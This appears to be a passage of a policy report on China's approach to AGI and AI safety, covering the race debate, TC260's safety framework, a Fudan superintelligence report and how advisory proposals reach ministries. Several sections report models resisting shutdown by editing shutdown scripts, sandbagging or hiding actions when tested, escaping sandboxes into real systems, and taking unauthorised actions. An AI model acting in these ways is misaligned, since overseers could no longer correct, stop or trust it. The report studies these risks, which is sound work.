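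The two sides are partly answering different questions. Racing means trying to reach AGI first, and soon. A government could want AGI eventually and fund some research on it without racing. Evidence of interest in AGI therefore doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, and the weaker claims in the Jamestown case could still be true despite the lack of a crash programme.

Jamestown relies most heavily on documents, but it often reads more into them than the text supports. Its key example is a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, where officials were told to coordinate general-purpose large models (通用大模型) with industry-specific ones. Jamestown concludes from this that AGI had entered the core of national industrial strategy, but the ministry was referring to a kind of product that Chinese companies already sold. The article also quotes the AI Plus opinions, but the quoted passages concern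 agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, and none contains the Chinese term for AGI.

Xi's speeches are harder to classify. Jamestown concedes that he did not use the term AGI in 2018, when he urged scientists to venture into unexplored areas of AI, but thinks his plans presupposed it. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the lead in AI. The official headline on that session, archived by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, emphasizes self-reliance and application. Xi also called for using the "new whole-nation system" for AI, in a sentence that People's Daily reprinted in August 2026. He evidently supports a concentrated state effort on AI in general, and both sides of the dispute can quote him in support.

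In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic's best documentary evidence is a People's Daily commentary published a couple of months after the Politburo first mentioned general AI in 2023. It explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, which suggests that the term meant general-purpose AI. The Believer cites Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi and who wrote in the same newspaper in February 2025 that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong". All of these articles predate the 2026 five-year plan, and a sceptic now also has to explain the plan's AGI clause.

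Funding still supports the sceptics' view, but less clearly than before. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI finance over five years. According to ChinaTalk, the money was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI hardware, and its chief executive named AGI as the ultimate goal. In these examples, the money explicitly linked to AGI came from a company.

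Spending is a poor guide to intentions because the same data centre can switch between serving chatbots and training new models. The Skeptic's argument that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips needs updating, because by October 2026 People's Daily was reporting the country's first computing pool on that scale. A pool may combine several sites, though, so it might not be able to train a single very large model.

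The best evidence that China is not racing to build AGI is the way it organises its AI policy. AI Plus has numerical targets, a planning ministry that explains its progress in public, test centres for whole industries and a hearing before the premier. No comparable arrangement for AGI is visible. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and ChinaTalk found no effort to centralise resources. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition" over AI. The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, which it may be, but his statement is consistent with the administrative record.

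Jamestown's organisational evidence is mostly local. Jamestown cites a general AI competition in Inner Mongolia with more than 120 companies and another in Anhui with more than 300 teams. Both were contests for applications, so "general AI" in their titles probably meant large models. Jamestown also cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is a much better example because its researchers are trying to build AGI with public support.

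The state has also begun to treat advanced AI as something to guard. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The ministry said attackers could use them against critical infrastructure and government systems. The controls would exempt technology that developers have already made public, for instance as open source. These concerns are about present-day security, and a government could have them without any plan for AGI.

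The behaviour of Chinese laboratories is the strongest evidence for the Believer's view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says AGI is his company's goal, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Baidu's Robin Li is more doubtful. A 2026 article in The Wire China says two recent models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, surprised people who thought Chinese laboratories had lost interest in frontier AI. It blames this surprise on analysts who took Beijing's focus on deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled".

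That objection is sound, because officials can promote AI in factories while companies work on something more ambitious, and success in one may help the other. But good models are evidence about the companies that made them and don't show what the Politburo wants.

State-backed laboratories are more informative, because they answer to the government and some work openly on AGI. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, discussed AI Plus from the standpoint of general AI at a forum in Beijing. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he expected general and specialised abilities to merge, and called scientific discovery the best use of AI and its ultimate test. He also listed faster "self-iteration" among the improvements AI needs. That October, People's Daily cited his laboratory's "AGI4S" plan as one example of serious research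 in an article defending Chinese AI.

Zhou's speech supports Jamestown's claim that deployment and frontier research can reinforce each other, but not the further claim that AGI is a top priority, because one laboratory's plans don't amount to a national plan. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that two changes would signal a real race: the government or major investors rapidly centralising resources, and a different tone in their public statements. In October 2026 the State Council was still telling ministries to let practical applications lead.

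## Loss of control and other risks

The CPPCC members who discussed AI Plus in July 2026 agreed that China must hold a "bottom line" on security. The Chinese word for security, 安全, also means "safety", so the subject is broader in Chinese than in English. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework on AI risk. China Daily (2024) translated the word as "security" when describing the framework, but the latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), uses "safety" in its English title.

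Officials and advisers use 安全 for at least four concerns: harmful content that could disturb society, cyberattacks and other misuse, dependence on foreign technology, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A measure that helps with one may not help with the others.

### Who presses each concern

Harmful content, which a model can produce even while fully under its developer's control, probably matters most to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which retells a Reuters report. TC260's framework lists the risks that attackers will get a model to produce illegal text and that false or biased training data will distort its values. A commentary in the Korean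 outlet OhmyNews adds that the framework also covers threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they and an algorithm have selected.

The CPPCC members who talk most about cyberattacks run security companies. In March 2026, Zhou Hongyi of 360 said that "hacker agents" had turned cyberattacks from contests between people into unequal contests between people and machines. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reports that he wanted to use AI to govern AI. He recommended that the state support companies with both security and AI skills in building agents that deal with software flaws, trace attacks, and protect critical infrastructure and industrial networks. 360 is one such company, and Qi Xiangdong, who has also warned about agents, chairs a competitor, Qi'anxin.

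Scientists who don't run security companies share the founders' worry. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers in London, where they signed a statement that non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). Their statement makes Zhou's diagnosis more credible but doesn't establish that his remedy is the best one. The scientists asked countries to work together on prevention, which would not necessarily bring security companies new customers.

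Ministers as well as industry worry about foreign technology. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. TC260 also classes export controls as an inherent risk of AI, in the same broad category as a model making things up. It accuses "individual countries" of cutting off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The classification is odd because a trade restriction is not a defect in the technology. It lets officials present Chinese chips as a safety measure, but running a model on them doesn't make it easier to stop if it ignores its instructions.

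The regulator, as well as scientists and former officials, has expressed concern about loss of control. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack real systems.

### Wu Hequan and Li Meng on keeping people in charge

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering approaches control as an engineer. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that language models struggle with practical industrial work, and that agents are useful because they learn from repeated attempts and can use databases and other tools. The same abilities worry him. An agent can absorb false information, clash with other agents or do things that nobody authorised. If it causes damage, the fault may lie in the model's training,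 a tool, the agent's memory or a vague instruction, so it is hard to say who is responsible. Wu made five suggestions:

- Give agents wide access for simple searches, but set strict limits where money or private data are involved.
- Record every decision, use of a tool and change to an agent's memory, so that investigators can trace a failure.
- Start an agent on simple, low-risk tasks and extend its authority as it earns trust.
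- Agree common standards for communication between agents, and rules for permissions and users' consent.
- Let users ask an agent for a plan, which a person then approves or rejects.

These are sensible rules for the agents that companies now sell. They work only if an agent cannot change its own permissions or falsify its records, so they would be much weaker against a system that tried to evade them. Extending trust gradually has a similar weakness, because an agent that behaves well on small tasks may behave differently on large ones.

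Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science, objects to where AI development is heading as well as to its methods. He described a possible progression from assistants to agents, then humanoid machines, and eventually superintelligence. In China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), he asked whether humanity needs or wants this progression, and whether people could steer it if it happened. He thinks AI should remain a "super tool" or, at most, a "tool-like partner".

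This amounts to opposing superintelligence as a goal, which is a stronger position than Wu's. But Li doesn't propose a ban or explain how a regulator would know that an AI system had stopped being a tool. An agent that plans its own work is arguably close to that boundary already. Li is also enthusiastic about companion robots and smart toys that offer "emotional value", and thinks the companion robot market could eventually rival the traditional toy industry. Other Chinese researchers consider emotional attachment to machines one of the most serious risks.

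### OpenClaw at Shanghai's local sessions

Shanghai's legislature and political conference discussed AI in early 2026, soon after an open-source personal agent called OpenClaw became popular worldwide. On 5 February Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报, 2026) called the enthusiasm for OpenClaw an out-of-control "digital carnival" and repeated a remark that AI had switched from manual driving to self-driving. It then quoted Liu Chen, a deputy to the city's people's congress and a director of the technology company 合合信息, on the dangers of the technology.

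Liu said criminals were using AI to make convincing pictures of damaged goods and claim refunds from online shops without returning anything. The pictures cost nothing, can be made in bulk and are hard to detect, while proving the fraud is slow and expensive for small merchants. He asked for a fast track for merchants' complaints, software on shopping platforms to detect fake pictures, more use of digital watermarks, and video of goods as merchants pack and send them.

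The software in Liu's example does exactly what the criminals want, and none of this concerns an agent that escapes its owner's control. On the same page, the city CPPCC member Tan Limin said agents were an opportunity because they let one-person companies create great value. He wanted foreign specialists to set up such companies in Shanghai. The novelist Chen Danyan, another deputy, worried about AI in literature. The people quoted responded to a famous agent by talking about fraud, business and writing, though the reporters may have left out other remarks.

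TC260 lists four other types of risk that apply to an agent like OpenClaw. A shopkeeper might let such an agent use her email, shop account and bank account to handle refunds.

| Type of risk | How it could go wrong for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief steals the agent's login, or she has given it more access than it needs |
| Reasoning and planning | She asks for fewer complaints, and the agent refunds every customer |
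| Tools | A tampered plug-in falsely reports that parcels never arrived |
| Memory | Someone plants a false customer history, which affects later decisions |

The agent that refunds everyone comes closest to loss of control, because it pursues its task in a way its owner didn't intend. But she could presumably disconnect it once she noticed. The danger is greater if an agent can also prevent her from noticing or disconnecting it.

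### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has revised its framework every September. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, after developing it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The document covers three broad categories of risk. Inherent risks come from models, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from the use and misuse of AI. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

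Official descriptions of loss of control have become more detailed each year. The sources for the first two rows are The Straits Times and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

| Version | What it contains on loss of control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | First edition |
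| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Finer categories and principles for grading risks |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of improving itself; models have reportedly resisted shutdown and deceived testers | Separate headings for agents and embodied AI |

According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The commentary used the phrase "AI breaking loose".

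The most striking addition to version 3.0 is a passage in the preface saying that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise their own learning and recursively improve themselves. The preface gives no measurements of this trend, but says people should watch whether its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. A committee under the internet regulator thus adopted the idea of recursive self-improvement, although MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute did not use the term for their own work.

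The drafters gave more concrete evidence of bad behaviour. Citing industry reports, they described models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and models that deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done after detecting that they were being tested. They also described models that broke out of an isolated environment and entered real systems to improve their test scores. This last example probably refers to OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the drafters did not name any company.

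These incidents show that "loss of control" (失控) can refer to an agent that exceeds its permissions, which its operators can usually shut down, or to a system that nobody can stop, which would endanger everyone. The Cyberspace Administration and two ministries used the first meaning in May 2026, when they named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. TC260 divides the subject across its three categories. Disobedience and deception are inherent risks of models, attacks that an agent starts by itself are application risks, and escape from human control is a derivative risk. This suits engineers, who can treat disobedience as a fault to fix, but it separates the early signs from the escape they might foreshadow.

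The drafters would decide how strictly to treat a system by looking at where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A modest tool that millions of people relied on could therefore deserve close attention, and so could a very capable model with few users. OhmyNews counts five grades of risk.

The appendix on agents recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk operations. It also says that an organisation retiring an agent should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running, which matters if an agent can leave copies of itself behind. The Korean commentary compares this approach to managing staff.

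Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace described three layers of testing in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The framework also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences.

The framework is not a law. In an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law called it a ruler (尺子) that regulators could use to measure companies. He thought that companies would also follow it to win customers' trust. This is plausible, especially if the regulator that guided the drafting also supervises the companies. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, told 央广网 that China still lacked regular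 professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Until such tests exist, regulators will find it hard to measure companies against the framework. A binding standard for agents is still being prepared.

The framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" of governance in the same paragraph that recommends research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. It evidently aims for both, and its principles do not include a pause in development.

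### The Fudan report on superintelligence

In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence") for a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. It follows up a shorter treatment from 2025. The report is mainly a work of philosophy from a university think tank, so it isn't evidence of government policy. It is unusual, though, because it treats superintelligence as a practical problem that policymakers should already be working on.

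They define superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses people in key abilities to think and act, such as scientific discovery, strategic planning and managing resources. They reserve 通用人工智能 for AI close to human-level general intelligence, so they clearly mean AGI by it. But in their introduction they also describe superintelligence as having first-person experience, self-awareness and knowledge of how to preserve itself. This second definition is much more demanding, and a system that could plan better than any government would be dangerous even if it had no experiences.

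The authors reject three common assumptions about AI. The first is that it develops smoothly from narrow systems to AGI and then superintelligence; they expect breaks at which a tool becomes an agent. They also object to sorting AI or its risks into levels, as the European Union does, and to treating AI simply as a tool. In their view, these assumptions suit "empirical" risks, such as false information, but not the "ontological" (存在论) risks of superintelligence, which are changes in how people live and what kind of beings they are. "Ontological risk" is easy to confuse with "existential risk", which in English usually means human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

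To explain how risk changes, Yang and colleagues borrow from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described people as always living inside shared spaces: "bubbles" for intimate pairs, "globes" for nations or religions, and "foam" for modern societies in which people are connected but separate. Yang and colleagues say that people and AI now form such spaces together, and they call the resulting danger "spherical risk" (球状风险). The risk builds up inside a relationship over time. They think its probability is hard to estimate, partly because the relationship changes what the person believes and wants.

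Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and died by suicide about two months later. His father has sued Google. The authors argue that the chatbot took the place of a partner but could not carry a partner's responsibilities. The case supports their claim that a relationship with AI can cause grave harm, though they present the chatbot's role as established when it has yet to be tested in court. The case is limited as evidence about superintelligence, because Gemini is not superintelligent and the authors call it a system without consciousness. It also suggests that Li Meng's "tool-like partner" could be risky even if it never surpassed people.

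#### Thresholds for frontier models

The paper contrasts its approach with a framework for managing frontier AI risk written by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It has six steps: identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the risks, evaluate them, reduce them, and govern the whole process. The thresholds include yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark unacceptable danger.

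Yang and colleagues accept that this works for ordinary AI but think it fails for AGI and superintelligence, because nobody can calculate the probabilities or draw clear boundaries around the risks. That objection is too strong, because a laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and decide in advance to stop if it succeeds, without knowing the probability of catastrophe. The objection applies better to harms like the one in the Gavalas case, where it is unclear what to measure when setting a red line.

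The Shanghai laboratory has also described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. On this view, China would have a reason to share safety research even with competitors.

#### A contract between people and machines

The report's main recommendation is an "intelligent contract" (智能契约) between people and AI. Despite the similar name, it is not the self-executing "smart contract" of blockchain software, which the authors criticise for reducing human dealings to code. Theirs would change as disputes arose, through a five-step loop:

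1. The AI system monitors its interactions for signs of moral uncertainty.
2. It compares the situation with records of human preferences and measures how far it is from familiar ground.
3. If two duties conflict, such as saving a life and protecting privacy, it marks the conflict as "both" true and false instead of choosing. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so this label stops the system from reasoning its way to an arbitrary action.
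4. It suspends the decision and sends a plain-language account to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
5. The committee decides, and its decision becomes a new rule for the system.

The second step relies on a calculation. For each piece of text, the system compares its own prediction error with that of a well-calibrated reference model, and adds up the differences:

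F = Σ [−log p(live model) + log p(reference model)]

Here p is the probability each model assigned to the text that actually appeared. With base-2 logarithms, a word adds 2 to the total if the live model assigned it a probability of one in eight and the reference model assigned it one in two. When F passes a limit that people have set, the system stops and requests help.

This measures surprise rather than moral difficulty, so unusual slang might set off the alarm, while a fraud that looks like a routine payment might not. The paper sets design targets of catching at least 90 percent of moral conflicts and rolling the system out globally within three years, but it reports no trial showing that the measure can find moral conflicts at all.

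They would also build an "ethicist AI" (伦理学家AI), partly in response to Bengio's "scientist AI". It would map where people's moral judgments agree and differ. In disputes it would look for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. It would also test the contract against extreme scenarios and call the parties together when the contract failed. A Nash equilibrium is a strange standard for an ethicist, because it can be stable and still leave everyone worse off than another arrangement would.

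The report is least convincing on who is in charge. Its summary promises that people will keep the final decision, but it later gives a superintelligence a vote in revising the contract, equal to that of a person who has refused all technological enhancement. The report argues that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a command from people too weak to enforce it. That is a fair point, but people would be just as unable to enforce a contract with equal votes. The report concedes in its conclusion that a superintelligence might reinterpret every line of the contract.

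The paper's simplest advice, which may be its most useful, is to respond to risks early, with ethical guidance while they are small and compulsory measures as they grow. It illustrates this with the story of the physician Bian Que, who warned a ruler about an illness that had just reached his skin. The ruler ignored him until it had reached the marrow and could not be cured. Yet the paper leaves the law until the marrow stage, when it would be too late to help. The advice also assumes that risks appear gradually, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that superintelligence will arrive through sudden breaks.

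### The case for precaution

Chinese official documents contain the parts of an argument for acting against loss of control before anyone is sure that it will happen:

- Developers may build AI that plans and acts better than people, and its abilities may increase suddenly.
- Such systems may break rules or resist correction while they pursue the tasks people give them.
- If people lost control of a system like this, the damage could threaten human survival, and there might be no way to undo it.
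- Some precautions would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost, but only if developers take them in advance.

The evidence is strongest for rule-breaking by AI agents. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests. The same month, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around one of the institute's sandboxes. But the 19 actions did no known harm, and breaking out of a test falls far short of escaping all human control.

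A sudden leap in AI ability is more speculative, and many senior Chinese scientists expect AGI to take a long time. But if the damage would be permanent, even a fairly small chance of it could justify a good deal of effort. Most of the practical disagreement is about how burdensome the precautions would be, because recording what agents do is much less burdensome than stopping the training of more powerful models.

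Critics can reply that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms. Liu Chen's merchants are losing money now, and a debate about superintelligence won't help them. Precaution does compete with other problems for officials' time, but some measures address both present harms and loss of control. Wu's permissions and records would limit ordinary damage from agents and also make it harder for a more capable system to act unobserved. Other measures, such as watermarks on pictures of broken goods, address only present harms.

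Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suspects that safety talk serves American companies. Dong notes that Anthropic first gave selected institutions access to Mythos, and that American institutions largely set the standards for judging American models. In Dong's view, access depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. Dong therefore argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" also serve as industrial policy by protecting certain companies and making export controls look respectable.

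The suspicion is reasonable, but selective access would also make sense if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic says. China's own state security minister apparently thinks it is dangerous. Dong accepts that frontier models carry real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but says it is hard to tell a safety motive from a commercial one when the same words can express either. A warning may also be true even if the company giving it profits, as Zhou Hongyi's company might.

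Dong proposes relying less on anyone's motives. Before release, outside testers would use repeatable tests to check whether a model can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did, and cryptography could prove this to outsiders without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Dong compares this to Cold War arms control, in which rivals inspected each other because they lacked trust.

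The British tests are a good example of what Dong wants, because a foreign government institute found faults in American models. Such tests show how a model behaved, but they don't prove that it is safe. Dong acknowledges that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, and therefore wants continuous, independent checks. China's present system also uses outside testing, but Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

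Wen argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that innovation without safety could become destructive and that safeguards should match the level of risk. He rejects others' fear that precaution will slow development. The delay to chatbots in 2023 gives him some support, since companies released several major products once the rules took effect that August, and the wait does not seem to have seriously harmed the industry.

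But that delay affected chatbot releases and lasted only months. Serious precautions against loss of control might require companies to limit training of their most capable models, perhaps for years. That would be a much harder choice for a country that believes it is behind. When American researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and he did not offer to slow down.

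## How advice reaches leaders and ministries

Chinese advisers' requests range from a national AGI project to limits on what AI agents may do. These requests reach officials in writing, in lectures to the leadership and at meetings with government departments. Written requests are the easiest to trace, because every filed proposal is supposed to get a reply and some local governments publish their replies.

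### From proposal to reply

A CPPCC proposal normally goes through six steps:

1. The author submits the text online.
2. The CPPCC's Committee on Proposals screens it. The committee may file it, merge it with similar proposals or turn it into a less formal comment.
3. The CPPCC sends it to a government body. If it concerns several departments, one leads and the others contribute. Shenzhen's commerce bureau handled 86 proposals from the city's CPPCC in 2025, but in 45 of those cases it had only a supporting role.
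4. Officials contact the author. The Shenzhen bureau calls direct contact a "hard requirement" and approaches members before it starts work on their proposals.
5. The lead department sends a written answer. It must do so whether or not it adopts the proposal, as CGTN (2025) explained.
6. The department records an outcome, such as "solved or adopted" or "kept for reference".

The 2026 annual session closed on 11 March, and the CPPCC held its meeting on handling the new proposals on 30 March. Shi Taifeng, a Politburo member and CPPCC vice-chairman, gave the speech (CPPCC National Committee, 2026). New rules had taken effect since the previous session. The CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026) reports that its Standing Committee adopted them in August 2025, and that staff now try harder to combine similar proposals so that fewer ministries answer the same request. Each year the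 CPPCC also picks a small number of "key proposals", 76 in 2025, and follows their progress more closely.

NPC deputies' suggestions follow a similar route. China Daily's *Govt departments work with NPC deputies to promote whole-process people's democracy* (2025) reports 9,160 suggestions from the March 2025 session and another 150 afterwards. The law on deputies has long given government bodies three months to reply, or six if the subject is broad or difficult, and CPPCC proposals usually have a similar timetable. Local departments can be quick. By 5 June 2025, Shanghai's civil affairs bureau had finished handling all but seven of that year's 183 suggestions and proposals, and those seven had arrived late.

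CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026) gives the latest national figures. In 2025, departments under the State Council handled 8,754 suggestions and 4,868 proposals, more than 95 percent of each total, and finished them all on schedule. They said they had adopted more than 4,900 recommendations and introduced over 2,200 related policy measures. The number of adopted recommendations equals about 36 percent of the suggestions and proposals handled, but this may not be the adoption rate, because one proposal can contain several recommendations and CGTN does not explain what the departments counted as adoption.

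Local departments often report much higher rates. The table shows the outcomes the Shanghai bureau recorded for cases it led or shared. These cases concern subjects such as elderly care rather than AI, but Shanghai uses the same kind of label for AI proposals.

| Outcome | Deputies' suggestions | CPPCC proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Solved or adopted | 64 | 28 |
| Being solved | 1 | – |
| Planned | 3 | 1 |
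| Kept for reference | 9 | 3 |

Shenzhen's commerce bureau went further and gave all 41 of the proposals it was responsible for the top grade, "solved or basically solved". Some of the 41 authors probably didn't get what they wanted. Departments have a reason to grade generously, since a high grade reflects well on their work.

The CPPCC also sends officials shorter reports on policy and public opinion, which may matter more than proposals because leaders can write instructions on them. According to CGTN, the CPPCC received 75,648 submissions in 2025 and adopted 17,223, and officials responded with feedback or instructions on 1,057 occasions. "Adopted" probably means that CPPCC staff chose to use a submission, not that policy changed. The Committee on Proposals also turned material from proposals into 450 of these shorter reports that year. None of these totals shows how many submissions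 or reports were about AI, let alone AGI.

### Pudong's answer on large models

A reply from Pudong, a Shanghai district with many AI companies, shows what "solved or adopted" can mean. In 2025 the district's Federation of Industry and Commerce, which represents private business, submitted proposal 049 to the Pudong CPPCC, on speeding up the development of large AI models. The district's science, technology and economy committee led the response and consulted the local offices for internet regulation, planning, data, health and finance. It replied on 23 April in *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第049号提案的答复* (上海市浦东新区科技和经济委员会, 2025).

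The reply praises the federation's account of the difficulties that large models face in Pudong, then answers under five headings. These presumably follow the federation's requests, but the reply does not reprint the proposal.

| Subject | What Pudong already had | What the committee promised next |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A computing centre under construction, and a 2024 project to coordinate computing with electricity supply | Faster construction and more capacity |
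| Data | More than 400 sets of data from national and city authorities | A collection of government texts for training models, and support for others in fields such as medicine, transport and finance |
| Financial support | A dedicated policy for large models, with vouchers for buyers, rewards for building computing clusters and help with premises | Support under the existing policy |
| Applications | Products from more than 40 companies with specialised models, and a medical model at a local hospital | More showcase projects under a city-wide plan |
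| Safety and privacy | Monitoring of more than 40,000 government network addresses, and a compliance office opened in October 2024 | No specific new measure |

Most of what the committee offered was therefore in place or under way before it answered. On financial support, the clearest case, it wrote that the district had "already issued" a policy and listed six kinds of help available under it. The plans for data come closest to a new commitment, but they have no budget or deadline, and the committee may have made them before it received the proposal. The committee ended its reply by promising to build an industry that would serve Shanghai and connect with the rest of the country.

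The committee marked the proposal "solved or adopted" at the top of the first page. The label is defensible if "adopted" means that officials agree with the request and are working on it, but it doesn't show that the federation caused any of the policies in the table. The federation may have asked for some of them in earlier years, and local officials probably talk to business groups often, but this reply is not evidence of either.

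Nor is it about AGI, since the committee wrote only about general-purpose and specialised large models (通用和垂类大模型).

A reply from the southern city of Shantou is slightly more promising evidence of influence. The local business federation there also wanted more support for AI, and the city's industry bureau gave its own reply the top grade. 汕头市工信局's *关于市政协十四届五次会议第20260029号提案的答复* (2026) first describes what the city already had, including 49 sizeable industrial companies related to AI. The federation had also asked for maps of the local industry and of companies the city might attract, and the bureau promised to speed up work on both. These requests are specific enough to recognise in the reply, though "speed up" suggests that the work may already have begun.

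No published reply from a national ministry is known to mention general AI or AGI. One may exist, because ministries post replies on their own websites and do not publish all of them. A reply to Zhu Songchun's 2023 proposal for a national AGI project would be especially useful, since the ministry would have had to explain which parts it accepted. Without such a document, the formal system for answering proposals provides very little evidence of what ministries think of AGI.

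### Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo

A scientist who lectures at a Politburo study session speaks to the top leaders directly instead of through papers. On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning lectured there on the development and supervision of AI. It was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one in 2018.

Almost nothing is known about what Zheng told the Politburo. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* reproduces the official readout in both languages. Only two sentences of the readout cover the briefing. According to them, Zheng explained the subject and made recommendations, and the Politburo listened carefully and held a discussion. The rest covers Xi's speech.

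Xi said AI brought both "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks and challenges. He wanted officials to move faster on laws, policies, ethical standards and rules for using AI. He also told them to build a system to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would remain "safe, reliable and controllable". The readout doesn't give an example of an emergency or name a ministry to build the system.

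Foreign specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. In comments DigiChina published soon afterwards, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that Chinese leaders had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before, and thought it unusual for such a document to spend a whole paragraph on safety. But they pointed out that ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency plan, revised two months before the session, already contained similar mechanisms. They also doubted that the speech would speed up work on standards, because the agencies responsible already had detailed plans.

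Their doubt seems justified so far. China released the first three versions of its AI safety framework in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the speech does not appear to have changed the timetable.

Helen Toner of CSET noted that the readout did not mention large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She described Zheng as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and took the choice of speaker as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer developments. Her reading is reasonable, but Zheng has his own theory of AGI and wrote about routes to general AI a few months later, so he may well have raised the subject with the Politburo.

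Qian calls the briefing the "most direct example" of the growing influence of Chinese scientists who think about AGI. It shows that Zheng had access, but showing influence would require finding his recommendations in a later decision, and neither his text nor the discussion is public. Xi's speech is weak evidence of influence. A general secretary is unlikely to improvise a speech on a scheduled subject, so his staff had probably written most of it before Zheng spoke. Any overlap with Zheng's views may mean that the staff saw his text in advance and drew on it, or that the organisers picked a speaker whose views already suited the leadership.

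Xi also said in the speech that AI could be an "international public good". Singer thinks this phrase came from statements by international groups of scientists, such as one issued in Venice in 2024. But the resemblance is limited, because the scientists applied the phrase to AI safety, whereas Xi applied it to AI itself and went on to talk about helping developing countries. He had also used similar language about Chinese vaccines in 2020, so his speechwriters could have thought of it without the Venice statement.

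### Shaanxi's departments answer in print

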